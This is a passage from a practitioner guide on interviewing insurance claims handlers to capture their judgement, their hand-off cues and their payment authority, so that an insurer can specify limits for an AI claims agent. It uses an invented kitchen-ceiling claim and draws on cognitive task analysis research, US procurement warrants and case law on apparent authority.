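This invented exchange is about a kitchen ceiling that came down three weeks after the customer noticed a stain on it. The policy excludes slow leaks. A real interview would be less orderly and take much longer.

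| Interviewer | Handler | What the question obtained |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me about a recent claim that someone new would have got wrong." | "The kitchen ceiling, last week. She'd seen a stain three weeks before it fell, and I paid." | A case in which experience made a difference |
| "Take me through it from the start. I won't interrupt." | "It came in on the Monday. I read the form, looked at the photos, rang her and paid. The plumber said a pipe joint had gone." | The whole story, with no reasons in it yet |
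| "So: form, photos, phone call, plumber's report, payment. What have I got wrong?" | "The report came on the Thursday. I'd paid on the Tuesday." | The right order, and a fact she can't have relied on |
| "On the Monday, with only the form, what did you think it was?" | "A slow leak. It says three weeks." | Her first reading, which is also the manual's |
| "What changed your mind?" | "The photos. Where the plasterboard had snapped, the edge was white." | A cue |
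| "What does a white edge tell you?" | "It hadn't been wet for long. After three weeks it'd be brown and soft." | What the cue means to her |
| "What did you want to find out when you rang?" | "What the stain was, then. She'd had a man in to reseal the bath, and it dried out. So that was another leak." | The purpose of the call, and a fact that isn't in the file |
| "What would a new colleague have done?" | "Seen 'three weeks' and refused it." | A likely error, for a person or an agent |
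| "Suppose the edge had been brown, and everything else the same." | "I wouldn't have paid on photos. I'd have sent someone round." | A fact that changes her decision |
| "Suppose it was white, but she'd never had anyone look at the stain." | "I'd still pay. I think. My colleague wouldn't." | A case on which the handlers may disagree |

The interviewer asked her what had changed her mind, and didn't suggest an answer. Asking "Was it the photos?" would have been quicker, but she might well have agreed even if the real reason was that the customer sounded honest on the phone.

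An agent that read only the claim form would have refused this customer. The agent's builders learned from the interview that there can be two leaks even when the form gives one date, that the broken edge of the board may be a way to distinguish them, and that somebody has to ask what the customer did about the stain.

They don't yet know whether the handler is right about plasterboard. Brown and colleagues say that the researcher's job in this kind of study is to understand how the expert reached a choice, not to judge whether it was a good one. An insurer needs to know both, so somebody should ask a building surveyor whether a white edge means what she thinks it means before her reading becomes an instruction that an agent applies to 600 claims a day.

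### A shorter method for less practised interviewers

Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge*, written from a practitioner's point of view, calls the critical decision method incredibly difficult to learn and extremely time-consuming. Laura Militello, who joined Klein's company in 1991, recalls in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026) that new interviewers had trouble getting people to come up with a suitably rich incident. Interviewers also often struggled to establish the timeline before starting on the detailed questions, and could end up with a jumbled account.

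*Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes three interviews and a table for combining the results. Militello led the team that developed the method for the US Navy, which wanted one its course designers could use without a long apprenticeship. Militello says people can use the interviews together or separately and don't have to follow a fixed order.

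The task diagram takes 20 minutes or less. The interviewer asks the handler to break the job of deciding a claim into three to six steps, draws them in a row and asks which ones need the most skilled judgement. The invented handler might give five: check the cover, find the cause, work out the cost, decide, write to the customer. If she circles "find the cause", the interviewer knows to spend the next hour on that step. The limit is six steps because people tend to give too much detail at this stage.

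In the knowledge audit, the interviewer then asks for short examples of different kinds of skill, so nobody has to find one perfect case. The questions come from research on how experts differ from novices, and the versions below are adapted to claims.

| Kind of skill | Question for the claims handler |
|---|---|
| Past and future | Have you ever opened a claim halfway through and known how it got there and where it was heading? |
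| The big picture | What do you have to keep track of while a claim is open? |
| Noticing | When did something in a photo or letter jump out at you that other people had missed? |
| Tricks of the trade | What do you do that gets more done with less effort? |
| Improvising | When did you see that the usual procedure wouldn't work, and what did you do? |
| Watching yourself | When did you realise that you had to change the way you were working? |
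| Anomalies | When did a claim look fine on paper but strike you as odd? |
| Equipment | When did the computer point one way and your own judgement another? |

For every example, the interviewer asks the expert what she noticed and did, and why a new colleague would find it hard. The answers go into three columns that both of them can see. In one of the Navy report's examples, a fire commander described searching a row of offices after an explosion. Novices learn to start at the source and work outwards, but he would start where people were most likely to be, while considering his crew's safety, and would check the safety data sheets for dangerous chemicals. An early version of the audit also had an optional question about what the expert would put into a scenario to teach somebody humility about the job. At an insurer, this question is a good way to collect hard cases for testing the agent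 later.

In a simulation interview, the interviewer brings a case instead of asking the handler to remember one. The handler works through a written claim and lists its main events and decisions. For each one, the interviewer asks what she thinks is going on, what she would do, which facts led her to those answers, what else could explain the facts and what mistake an inexperienced person might make. Militello and colleagues found that realism mattered surprisingly little and that a case on paper was enough if it was challenging. They advise against writing a new scenario, because that is hard to do well before anyone has studied the job. An insurer can instead use a closed claim with the names and outcome removed.

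The drawback of a paper claim is that the handler can't ring the customer. The interviewer can get round this by holding back some facts until the handler asks for them. A list of what she asked for, in order, is one of the more useful results, because it shows what the agent will need to find out before it decides.

After several interviews, the interviewer combines the results in what Militello and colleagues call a cognitive demands table. It has one row for each difficult judgement and columns for why it is difficult, what people get wrong, and which cues and strategies the experts use. In the row for the ceiling claim, the difficulty would be telling one leak from two, because the form asks for a single date. The common error would be refusing the claim, and the cues would be the broken edge and the repair to the bath. The table also makes it easier to see where two handlers contradict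 each other.

For the invented insurer, the task diagram and knowledge audit would fit into a first session with each person. The interviewer and interviewee would then be more used to talking this way, and the interviewer could use the critical decision method on the two or three claims that sounded most interesting.

### What the tests of these methods found

Militello and colleagues tested their method on 23 psychology graduate students who knew nothing about the work they would study. Twelve interviewed fire commanders about sizing up a fire, and the other eleven interviewed naval technicians about judging the threat from electronic signals. In each field, the researchers matched the students on age, sex and education and assigned them randomly to two groups. Everyone attended a two-hour introduction. One group then had a six-hour workshop on applied cognitive task analysis, while the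 other made up its own questions. Each student led one interview and sat in on another, with three hours set aside for each. Within a week they had four hours to fill in a cognitive demands table, write at least ten learning objectives and revise a training manual.

Militello and Hutton (1998), in *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*, reported that the techniques were easy to use and that the information and training materials they produced were accurate and important for training. In a later summary, Militello wrote that the students could obtain accurate and relevant information about how the experts thought after the six-hour workshop. These results with beginners suggest that an insurer could train one of its own staff in the techniques in about a day.

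Neither Militello's summary nor the abstract of the 1998 paper reports that these students did better than the ones who had made up their own questions, which is the comparison an insurer most needs. Even if they did, their six extra hours of training might explain some of the difference. The researchers gave the workshop to many other people, from Navy instructors to professional course designers. Some learned quickly, while others needed a lot of individual help.

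The critical decision method has been around longer, but there is little evidence on its reliability. Militello cites a 1987 study in which people reported the same incidents in the same way three and five months after the first interview. Such consistent accounts could still be wrong, since someone who has told a story several times may be remembering how they told it rather than what happened. In other research she cites, independent nurses judged the findings from such interviews to be accurate, useful and specific. The findings also included skills that the existing training materials had missed.

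Brown and colleagues accept that interviewees may misremember a decision or invent a better reason for it afterwards. They answer that retelling the story helps people recall it accurately, and that the method was never meant to establish exactly what happened. The second answer may satisfy a researcher studying how managers think, but it won't help an insurer that is about to turn the reason into a rule. The interviewer should therefore check the story against the file wherever the file covers it.

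The best evidence that these interviews are useful comes from training. Brown and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies of training based on cognitive task analysis. The average benefit was a difference of 0.871 standard deviations between groups, which most researchers would call large. But the people in those courses could ask questions and fill in gaps for themselves, which an AI agent with the same material may do badly or not at all.

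The shorter method may not save much interviewing time either. In Brown and colleagues' examples, 31 interviews with emergency commanders by the critical decision method produced just over 51 hours of recordings (about an hour and 40 minutes each), and 20 knowledge audits with business leaders produced just over 30 hours (about an hour and a half each). The main saving is probably in training the interviewer and writing up the results. If the insurer interviews three people for two sessions of two hours each, it will need 12 hours of conversation and probably at least another 12 to turn the notes into something usable.

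The interviewer also has to know enough about the work to follow it. Brown and colleagues recommend learning the vocabulary and procedures first, until the interviewer is almost an expert. A day spent reading the claims manual and some closed files would be a sensible minimum, and would also let the interviewer notice when the handler's story departs from the manual.

### When to watch, listen or read instead

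Interviews about past cases work badly for decisions the handler doesn't remember. If she settled nine burst-pipe claims yesterday, she may be unable to say anything about the fourth. For these claims, as Ericsson and Simon's argument suggests, it is better to sit beside her and ask her to say what she is looking at while she works. She can't do this while talking to a distressed customer, though, and a decision that takes half a second is over before she can put it into words.

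An observer who asks no questions can notice things she would never think to mention, such as a list of unreliable repair firms taped to her monitor, or the colleague she consults across the desk several times a day. The observer also sees how the work arrives and what interrupts it. She may follow the manual more closely than usual while being watched, so one morning is probably too short. Brown and colleagues note that some workplaces, such as emergency command rooms, are too sensitive to allow observers. Where observation is possible, researchers sometimes combine it with the critical decision method.

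Old files are the best source for anything that involves counting. If the handler says she always asks for a photograph of the pipe, 200 closed claims will show whether she does. They'll also show how common a problem is. In an interview, a vivid story about a customer who flooded his own bathroom can take up a quarter of the time, even if it happened once in ten years. But the files won't mention the resealed bath if the handler never wrote it down.

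The interview is most useful for learning why the decision-maker looked for something, what it meant to her and what would have changed her mind, which the documents leave out. It makes sense to read the files first, since they supply the cases to discuss, and to return to them afterwards to check what she said about her own habits.

### Putting the same claims to a panel

To find out whether three people would decide the same claim in the same way, the interviewer has to give them all the same claims. Militello and colleagues recommend using the simulation interview this way because it reveals situations in which more than one action is acceptable or the same facts support different readings.

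The invented insurer could give its six handlers 12 written claims. Several should differ in only one fact, such as whether the ceiling has a white edge or a brown one, and a few should be routine. The interviewer can also include one claim twice, with the names and rooms changed, to see whether each handler decides it the same way both times.

Before any discussion, each member must decide every claim alone and in writing, giving a reason and the one further fact they would most like to have. Klein and MacGregor warn that experts may be unwilling to disagree with one another for professional reasons, and in a claims office the newest handler is unlikely to contradict the most senior one. The panel then meets, sees the spread of answers without names and discusses the claims that divided it. The interviewer keeps both the original answers and any revised ones, since people may agree at the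 end of a long meeting only because they are tired.

Suppose four of the six handlers would pay for the ceiling even though the customer had never asked anyone to look at the stain, and two would refuse. Recording this as a majority for "pay" would be a mistake. Discussion might reveal that the two think a customer who ignores a stain has failed to look after her home, while the four think the stain is irrelevant if it came from another leak. They disagree about what the policy means, and the company has to settle that, because questioning the handlers further won't. On another claim, the split might disappear once everyone learns the age of the pipe, in which case the agent must obtain that fact before it decides. On a third, the handlers might agree about the facts and the policy but differ in how much doubt they will accept.

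The agent's designers need to respond differently to each of these, so the record should give the reasons for a split as well as the numbers. Agreement can also mislead, because six people who learned the job from the same manager can all be wrong in the same way.

### Letting an AI do the interviewing

Militello and colleagues ended their 1997 report with questions for future research, including whether software could take over part of the analysis and whether experts could carry one out on themselves. Language models have made both easy to try, and an insurer with 40 handlers in five offices would have an obvious reason to let software conduct the interviews.

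The 2026 research already described offers little guidance here, because none of the three projects tested whether an AI interviewer can get an experienced person to explain decisions from their own work. Su and colleagues used an AI interviewer, but the people it questioned were not interviewed as experts on any job. The Siemens project and Cho and colleagues' study drew on experts, but no AI interviewed them.

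The knowledge audit looks easier to hand over to a model than the critical decision method. It is a fixed list of questions with two standard follow-ups, so a model could probably put it to 40 people in writing and sort the answers. The critical decision method depends more on noticing what is missing. In the invented exchange above, the handler went from the photographs to the payment without giving a reason, and the interviewer had to notice that and go back to ask about it. A model might do that well, but somebody should check before relying on it.

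The handler may also be less candid with an AI interviewer. She has been told that an AI agent will take over her routine claims, and now an AI is asking her to describe the rules she bends. She may reasonably wonder where the transcript will go. Questions about mistakes and workarounds are better left to a human interviewer, who can stop writing in front of her.

AI-generated questions carry less risk than an AI interviewer, because a person can throw out the bad ones. A model could read a closed claim and suggest 20 "what if" questions that each change one fact. Many will be silly, but the handler can dismiss those in seconds, and her reasons are sometimes informative. A model could also compare her timeline with the dates in the file and list where they differ. It should do this before the second session, while she can still explain the differences.

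An insurer that wants to go further can run its own small trial. A person interviews three of the handlers and an AI interviews the other three, all about similar claims. Someone who doesn't know which set of notes is which then uses each set to predict how the panel will decide the 12 written claims. With only six handlers the result would be rough, and one talkative person could skew it, but it would test the AI on the insurer's own experts and claims.

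## Recording decision authority as numbers

If an interviewer asks the invented claims handler how much she may pay without checking with anyone, she might answer, "I use my discretion." That is probably true, but nobody can build an agent from it. The interviewer needs to find the point at which she takes the decision to her manager.

### From discretion to a figure

Payments she remembers are an easier starting point than the limit itself. The interviewer can ask for the largest claim she has recently paid without consulting anyone, the smallest she took to her manager because of its size, and the last time she made an exception.

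Suppose the first two answers are £2,800 and £4,200. The interviewer takes the £2,800 claim, changes only the amount, and asks the interviewee whether she would have paid it alone. At £3,500 and at £3,150, she says she would have asked first. At £3,000, she says, "Yes, I'd just pay that." These three answers narrow the gap from £1,400 to £150, and by now she may well volunteer that she works to £3,000.

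Halving the gap is quick because each answer covers more than the amount in the question. If she would ask about £3,500, she would also ask about £4,000. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, first posted in 2025, revised in 2026) applies the same logic to decisions with several factors. In its worked example, a research team decides whether to bid for a grant by answering seven yes-or-no questions, which gives 128 possible combinations. The expert judges only four combinations, and those answers settle 83 of the 128. The expert would not bid for a grant that didn't suit the project, however good everything else looked, and that answer alone settles 56.

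This shortcut works only if a better answer on one factor can never make the decision worse, as Kovalerchuk and Fegley acknowledge. Claim amounts don't always meet that condition. A handler may pay £2,900 on her own authority but take a £300 claim to her manager because it is the customer's fourth this year. The interviewer therefore has to ask whether the amount was the reason. If she has paid larger claims alone than some she passed on for their size, something else is affecting the decision, and more halving will produce a precise but meaningless figure. The last exception may show what that other factor is. Perhaps she paid £4,600 on her own in August, when her manager was away and a family had no kitchen.

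It also helps to ask what would happen if she paid £3,100 without permission. "The system won't let me" describes a different kind of limit from "Nothing, probably, but I wouldn't like to."

The closed files provide a check on the interview. If many recent payments fall just under some figure and very few just above it, people are probably working to a limit there, even if they call it something else. They may also be trimming or splitting payments to stay below it.

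### Limits that are not sums of money

A maximum payment restricts only one of the things an agent can do. The table lists questions about the other kinds of limit, with the invented insurer's provisional entries for its agent. The "excess" is the part of each claim that the customer pays.

| Kind of limit | Question for the handler | Provisional entry |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per case | What is the most you would pay on one claim without asking? | £3,000 |
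| Total per customer | If the same customer claimed again next month, would you add the two together? | £3,000 in any 90 days |
| Total per day | Has anyone ever queried how much you paid out in a day? | No figure from the handler; the insurer must set one |
| Discount | How much of the excess can you waive? | None |
| Time | How long can you keep a family in a hotel before you have to ask? | Three nights |
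| Number of attempts | How often do you chase a missing report before you try something else? | Two reminders |
| Class of case | Which claims can you never decide, however small? | Business premises; anyone injured |
| Actions that cannot be undone | What do you double-check because you couldn't take it back? | No payment to a newly changed bank account; no order to strip out a kitchen |

The handler may find some of these questions odd because she has never needed a set limit. She would feel foolish and stop long before sending a plumber 40 reminders, but software has no such feeling, so somebody has to choose a maximum. She has never needed a daily total either, because her working hours limit how much she can do.

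When an action can't be undone, the amount of money involved is a poor guide to the harm. Ordering a contractor to strip out a kitchen might cost the insurer only £400, but if the policy turns out to exclude the leak, the customer has lost their kitchen and the insurer won't pay to replace it.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, give a similar mix of example controls for business agents. In their examples, an agent must hand over payments above a threshold, get approval before emailing unfamiliar recipients and hand over commands that would destroy files. They distinguish hard rules, which block an action or send it to a person, from soft rules, which raise a warning that the system weighs with other information. They give no figure for the payment threshold, which is reasonable in a general framework, so each organisation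 has to set its own. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework in live use.

### How organisations write authority down

The insurer can adapt an existing format. The United States government has long put its buyers' authority in writing, and many of the documents are public. Each buyer, called a contracting officer, receives a certificate of appointment, known as a warrant. *1.603-3 Appointment*, part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, requires the certificate to state any limits on the officer's authority beyond those already in law or regulation. *1.602-1 Authority* also requires that officers receive clear written instructions on their limits and that the public be able to find out what those limits are.

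The government is rewriting the regulation. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) describes a move from rules to principles, with agencies adopting the new text through approved departures from the old one while formal rule-making continues. The US defence department told its contracting officers to use the new opening part from 1 February 2026. Even this version, published as *FAR Overhaul*, requires written instructions about what officers "can and cannot do", and the next sentence gives them wide latitude to use their business judgement. The discretion a handler talks about is therefore compatible with the number an insurer wants, since she can keep her discretion below that number.

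The most useful wording for an interviewer comes from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which buys communications and computing for the military. Its *5801.603-1 General* lists the statements that go on different officers' certificates, the broadest of which is "No limitations." One type of officer may spend up to $25,000 on any contract action for information technology that supports the Secret Service and certain other offices. In presidential election years, this limit rises to $100,000 from 1 April to 30 November. Another type may only close out finished contracts. Officers who buy for the White House Communications Agency can have one limit for most contract actions and another for orders under existing contracts, and they may not buy telephone services that charge by usage.

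DISA also sets the power to terminate contracts separately. Some officers may terminate contracts up to the same amount they may sign for, while one group that closes out contracts may not terminate any. The insurer should likewise set a separate limit on refusals and low offers, based on the amount the customer has claimed. A £3,000 limit on payments would not stop an agent from refusing a £40,000 claim, since a refusal pays out nothing, or from offering £2,900 for damage worth £9,000.

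Other federal offices set different limits for different methods of buying. FHWA, the federal highways agency, caps its most junior level of warrant at $100,000 under one part of the buying rules and $25,000 under another. The insurer might likewise give its agent a higher limit for repairs by a contractor on agreed prices than for cash payments.

The US Air Force prefers a few standard limits on the awards a contracting officer can sign. *MP5301.603-90 Selection, Appointment, and Termination of Appointment of Contracting Officers* allows warrants for zero dollars (administrative changes only), a standard federal threshold, $5 million, $25 million and unlimited sums. Anyone who wants a warrant above the federal threshold normally has to pass a two-hour open-book test, with marks for citing the right rule as well as for the right answer. An unlimited warrant also requires an interview with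 a board of at least five people. When an officer's limit changes, the Air Force issues a warrant with a new number and keeps the old one on file as inactive. An insurer could do the same, so that anyone checking an old payment can see which limit applied when it was made.

In England, boards of National Health Service trusts adopt schemes of delegation, which list types of decision and the posts that may take them, often with a financial limit for each post. These limits differ between trusts. The scheme gives authority to a post, so it still applies when the person in that post leaves. It also shows who may decide when a sum exceeds the first person's limit, which an agent needs to know too.

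Insurers use similar documents. A claims authority usually sets out which kinds of claim a handler may settle and up to what amount. At Lloyd's of London, insurers allow outside firms to accept business for them under contracts called binding authorities. These commonly limit the size of each risk and the total premium the firm may bring in during the contract. The American certificates quoted above limit only individual actions.

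Whatever format the insurer chooses, it has to specify whether a limit applies to each payment or to the whole claim. A burst pipe might lead to a £700 payment for drying equipment this week and a £3,400 repair next month. Under the convention in *FAR Overhaul*, a threshold normally applies to the final expected value of an action, including any options to buy more later. By the same reasoning, the burst pipe is a £4,100 claim from the first day, and an agent with a £3,000 limit should not start on it alone.

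### What a customer can rely on

An internal limit does not necessarily protect an organisation from outsiders' claims. Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which the organisation has given someone, from apparent authority, which its conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that person has.

The leading English case is Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1964. A director had acted as managing director of a property company, although the board had never appointed him. He hired a firm of architects, and the company later refused to pay them. The court made the company pay because the board had known how he was acting and had allowed it. The architects did not have to check the company's internal papers.

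The invented insurer could be in the same position. Suppose the handler has a written limit of £5,000 and offers a customer £5,600 in a letter on the company's headed paper. She has exceeded her actual authority, but the insurer put her in charge of the claim, and the customer has no reason to suspect a limit. A court might well hold the insurer to the offer. The customer's case would be weaker if he knew about the limit, or if he believed she had authority only because she said so. The details differ between countries, so the insurer should ask its lawyers.

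Governments often get more protection. A US contracting officer can bind the government only within their delegated authority. Under *FAR Overhaul*, a promise beyond that authority is an "unauthorized commitment", which becomes binding only if a sufficiently senior official later approves it. That official must confirm, among other things, that the government received some benefit, the price was fair and the money was available at the time. Under the US health department's rules, in a copy on CustomsMobile, contractors who take direction from an official without authority do so at their own risk.

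The Supreme Court applied this principle to insurance in Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill (1947). Farmers in Idaho had asked a local committee of the government's crop insurer whether it would cover wheat they had reseeded, and the committee said yes. The regulations excluded most of that wheat. When drought destroyed the crop, the court held that the government did not have to pay, because people who deal with the government must find out how far its officials' authority goes. That is easier to defend where the limits are public. The older American rule requires them to be public, but the corresponding section of the rewrite omits this requirement. A town that uses an agent to grant permits should therefore not assume it is in the same legal position as a shop.

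How these doctrines apply to software is less settled, because an agent in the legal sense is a person, unlike an AI agent. But the customer may not need to show that they apply, because he has a message from the insurer, sent by a system the insurer chose to have deal with him.

So the limit in the specification has to cover promises as well as payments. If the agent writes on Monday that the insurer will replace the whole ceiling, a payment limit that takes effect only on Thursday may be too late.

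### The written limit and the one she works to

The handler's authority letter allows her to pay up to £5,000. In practice, she checks with her manager above £3,000. The interviewer should record both figures and ask why they differ, because the reason affects what the agent should do.

A claims handler with a written limit of £5,000 may stop at £3,000 for many reasons. Her manager may have told her off over a £3,400 payment six years ago. An auditor may look at everything above £3,000, or the software may require a second quotation. She may never have received the letter that raised her limit. Or she may have learned that larger bills often include damage to joists, which she can't judge from a photograph. If so, the insurer would lose that knowledge by giving the agent a £5,000 limit.

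A handler can also exceed her written limit in practice. Repair prices rise while the limit in the letter stays the same, so a sum that once paid to repair a whole ceiling now pays for half. A manager who trusts an experienced handler may approve everything she sends with little checking, until she stops sending it. If she sometimes splits a repair bill, her limit in practice is £3,000 on most days but unclear on the days she splits one.

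She can report all this, but she can't grant the agent any authority, including her own £5,000 limit. The project team can't adopt some other figure just because she has worked safely to it. Her manager may not be able to grant the authority either, because a person can hold authority without having the right to pass it on. In the American system, contracting officers may appoint representatives to help oversee a contract, but the letter of appointment must state the extent and duration of the representative's authority and forbid the representative to delegate it further. An insurer should set similar terms for its agent, especially if the agent can assign work to other software.

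Whoever has the power to set claims authority, such as the claims director, should make the decision and put it in writing. Until then, the lower figure is safer, but it means more work for people. If one claim in ten falls between £3,000 and £5,000, the lower limit will send 60 of the agent's 600 daily claims to people. If each handler decides 20 claims a day, that is a day's work for three handlers, although checking a claim the agent has prepared may take less time than deciding it from scratch.

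That cost will put pressure on the director to choose £5,000, but the choice should depend on why the handler stops at £3,000. If the reason is a telling-off six years ago, keeping her limit would mean paying three people a day because of an old grievance. If she is concerned about possible damage to the joists, the insurer could allow the agent £5,000 on claims with no sign of structural damage and require a person to look at the rest.

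### From 20 claims to 600

Suppose the director sets the limit at £3,000 for now. The handler, with 20 claims a day, could pay at most 20 × £3,000 = £60,000 a day without review. The agent, with 600 claims a day, could pay 600 × £3,000 = £1,800,000. At the written limit of £5,000, the figures would be £100,000 and £3,000,000.

These are ceilings rather than forecasts. If the average payment is £900, the agent will pay out about £540,000 on an ordinary day. The ceiling matters when something goes wrong, such as a fault that makes the agent read every estimate as approved.

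The insurer should expect the agent's worst day to be worse than that of 30 handlers with the same limit, even if the agent's average losses are the same or smaller. The handlers could also pay out £1,800,000 in a day, but 30 people are unlikely to misread the same sentence in the same way on the same morning, and if several of them did, somebody would probably mention it to a colleague.

The insurer has to limit the total the agent can approve in a day. The handler never needed a separate limit on her total because she could only get through so many claims in a day, which kept it to £60,000 at most. The agent can get through 600, so holding it to the same total through the limit per claim alone would mean setting that limit at £60,000 ÷ 600 = £100, which would send nearly every claim to a person.

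The handler's old £60,000 would not work as a daily total either, because the agent would reach it after about 67 average claims. It makes more sense to base the total on an ordinary day. A total of £650,000 leaves room for a day about 20 per cent busier than usual and cuts the worst case by £1,150,000. When the agent reaches the total, it should stop paying and hand the remaining claims to people. The total should cover any 24-hour period, since a limit that resets at midnight would allow a faulty agent to pay £650,000 just before midnight and the same again just after.

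After a storm, genuine claims could exceed the total by mid-morning. The insurer can borrow an idea from DISA's election-year certificates and decide in advance what higher total applies after a storm, who may switch it on and when it ends. That is better than asking someone to choose a number during the emergency.

The calculation also assumes that the agent makes only one payment on each claim. If the £3,000 limit applies to each payment, the total the agent can pay on a claim is unlimited. It could settle a £14,000 repair bill as five payments of £2,800 without breaking the rule. The certificate wording in a 2009 archive copy of GSA's *Suggested Language for Certificates of Appointment for Contracting Officer Warrant Program* allowed purchases of up to $25,000 "per individual transaction". On its own, a limit like that gives people a reason to make more transactions, so federal buying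 rules also forbid officials to break up a large purchase merely to get under a threshold.

That prohibition depends on the buyer's motive, which is hard to establish for a person and harder for software. An agent might split a bill without intending to evade the limit, because the contractor sent one invoice for the kitchen and another for the hall. Customers might also learn that two small claims go through faster than one large one. Adding up payments is more reliable than judging motive, so the insurer should total everything the agent has paid or promised on the claim, and then everything for the same customer, address and bank account over the past 90 days. The drying equipment and the later repair will then count together, even though nobody did anything wrong by paying for them separately.

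The insurer needs a total per customer to catch this kind of splitting, because the £5,600 bill is £2,600 over the limit, which nobody would notice in a day's payments of £540,000. It also needs a daily total to catch a fault that slightly overpays 600 different people.

### What the number leaves out

A limit of £3,000 looks more certain in a specification than it was in the interview. The handler said she would pay a £3,000 claim without asking anyone, but would ask about one for £3,150. She has probably never had two claims that differed only by £150, and she might give slightly different answers on another day. The interviewer should record the range and the claims she based it on. The director can then choose a single figure, and readers will know it was chosen from a range.

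A number recorded alone can also hide the reason for it. If the handler is really concerned about the joists, an agent with a £3,000 limit will pay a £2,400 claim for a sagging ceiling and hand over a £3,200 claim for an expensive carpet. Both decisions follow the limit, but the first is what she was trying to avoid. An interviewer who asks why the limit isn't £2,000 or £4,000 has a fair chance of finding this out. Her other reasons for handing over a small claim belong with the questions about hand-offs, because a limit on the amount can't capture them.

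Numbers from a language model need even more care. Kovalerchuk and Fegley used Perplexity AI, an online service that drew on several models, to help organise 20 yes-or-no questions about whether to bid for a grant. When they asked it how to combine the answers, it proposed passing one group of three questions if at least two answers were yes, and bidding if at least six of the seven groups passed. It gave no justification for either threshold.

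Kovalerchuk and Fegley then asked Perplexity how to make sure that the combined answer was accurate. It gave three rules for combining the answers to the three questions, which covered the project's impact, its plan for publicising the results and its handling of risk. The first rule was a simple majority. The second gave impact half the weight and the other two a quarter each, with a pass mark of half. The third failed any project with low impact, whatever the other answers were. Perplexity applied the rules to one example, in which only the publicity plan was missing, and all three gave the same result. Kovalerchuk and Fegley point out that this agreement hid differences between the rules. For instance, a project with low impact and good answers to the other two questions passes under the first two rules and fails under the third.

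This demonstration covered a single decision and used models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. A current model might well give a reason for its thresholds, but without evidence of how this handler decides, the reason would be a guess, however sensible it sounded. A model asked to turn "large claims go to my manager" into a rule could easily write £2,500. In the specification, that figure would look just like one the interviewer had obtained from the handler and checked against 200 files.

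Each number should have a note of where it came from, what it counts, why it isn't higher or lower, who approved it and when someone will review it. If nobody knows the reason for the number, the interviewer should write that in the note.

The review date matters because money loses value. *FAR Overhaul* provides for thresholds set by statute to be adjusted for inflation every five years. The latest adjustment raised the threshold for the smallest purchases, which involve the fewest formalities, from $10,000 to $15,000. It also raised the simplified acquisition threshold, below which officials can use simpler procedures, from $250,000 to $350,000 (Federal Register, 2025). Both changes took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*. Some of DISA's certificates refer to the simplified acquisition threshold by name instead of giving a sum, so an officer's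 authority could grow by $100,000 overnight without anyone reconsidering whether that officer should have it. Tying the agent's limit to an index of repair costs would save the insurer some paperwork, but somebody should still have to approve each increase.

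## Finding the cases that people hand off because something looks wrong

With a limit of £3,000, the agent could pay a £900 claim for a leak under a kitchen sink without asking anyone. The handler in this invented example had a claim like that last month and sent it to her manager, though it was well within her own limit. When the interviewer asks why, she says, "It felt off." After some thought, she adds that the photographs looked older than the leak.

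She referred the £900 claim because she recognised something, although no rule required her to, and an agent that has only the rules will pay it. The rules do require her to refer claims for business premises and claims where someone was hurt, and the interviewer can copy those hand-offs straight into the specification.

Closed files are the quickest place to find more of these cases. The interviewer lists every claim the handler passed on in three months and crosses out the ones that a rule or her authority limit explains. If she passed on 90 of her 1,300 claims and rules or her limit explain 65, the interviewer should ask about the other 25. The list will miss claims that made her hesitate but that she settled alone. An extra request for photographs, or a claim that took three days instead of the usual hour, may reveal them.

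Surgeons hesitate in much the same way. Moulton and Regehr (2010), in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, describe how a surgeon who has been working automatically starts to think about each move. With their colleagues, they interviewed 28 surgeons for an hour each and watched five who specialised in the liver and pancreas through 29 operations. Slowing down could mean stopping, asking for quiet or concentrating harder. A companion paper, *'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010), separates the slowdowns that surgeons had planned, for example after studying a scan, from those prompted by something unexpected. The insurer's rules cover only the planned kind.

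These studies described how surgeons behave and didn't measure whether patients did better when the surgeon slowed down. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* adds that the researchers picked surgeons with good reputations, so others may respond differently. Leung and Moulton (2010), in *CONTEXTUALIZING THE USE OF HEURISTICS AND BIASES*, looked for psychosocial reasons, as well as faulty mental shortcuts, to explain why surgeons fail to slow down. A claims handler might similarly notice something odd and press on because the queue is long.

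### What she expected to see

Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, the theory behind the critical decision method, also explains why an experienced person stops. When she recognises a situation, she knows a typical response and has expectations about what else should be there and what will happen next. She carries on until something doesn't match those expectations, then stops and asks what kind of situation this is.

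In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a house to fight a kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but it didn't die down as he expected, and the living room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know the house had, and the floor had muffled its noise. He put his decision down to a sixth sense, but in the interview he could describe what had seemed wrong to him. The water had not worked on the fire, and the fire was too quiet for so much heat.

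The lieutenant knew only that the fire was not the kind he had assumed. The claims handler's unease is similar, and it doesn't mean that the customer is dishonest. Asking her "What made you suspicious?" invites her to make up a theory about the customer, so the interviewer will probably learn more by asking "What did you expect the photographs to look like?" She might answer that she expected wet, slightly swollen chipboard but saw black mould along the back of the cupboard and a rusty hinge.

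People can sometimes teach such cues once they have named them. Militello used interviews about past incidents to design training to help doctors at a children's hospital recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She reports that the training improved recognition and patients' outcomes.

### How much these feelings are worth

Family doctors see many children with minor infections and very few with serious ones, so their problem resembles the handler's. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) covered 3,890 children in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the illness seemed serious on the usual clinical grounds and, separately, any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if the doctor didn't know why.

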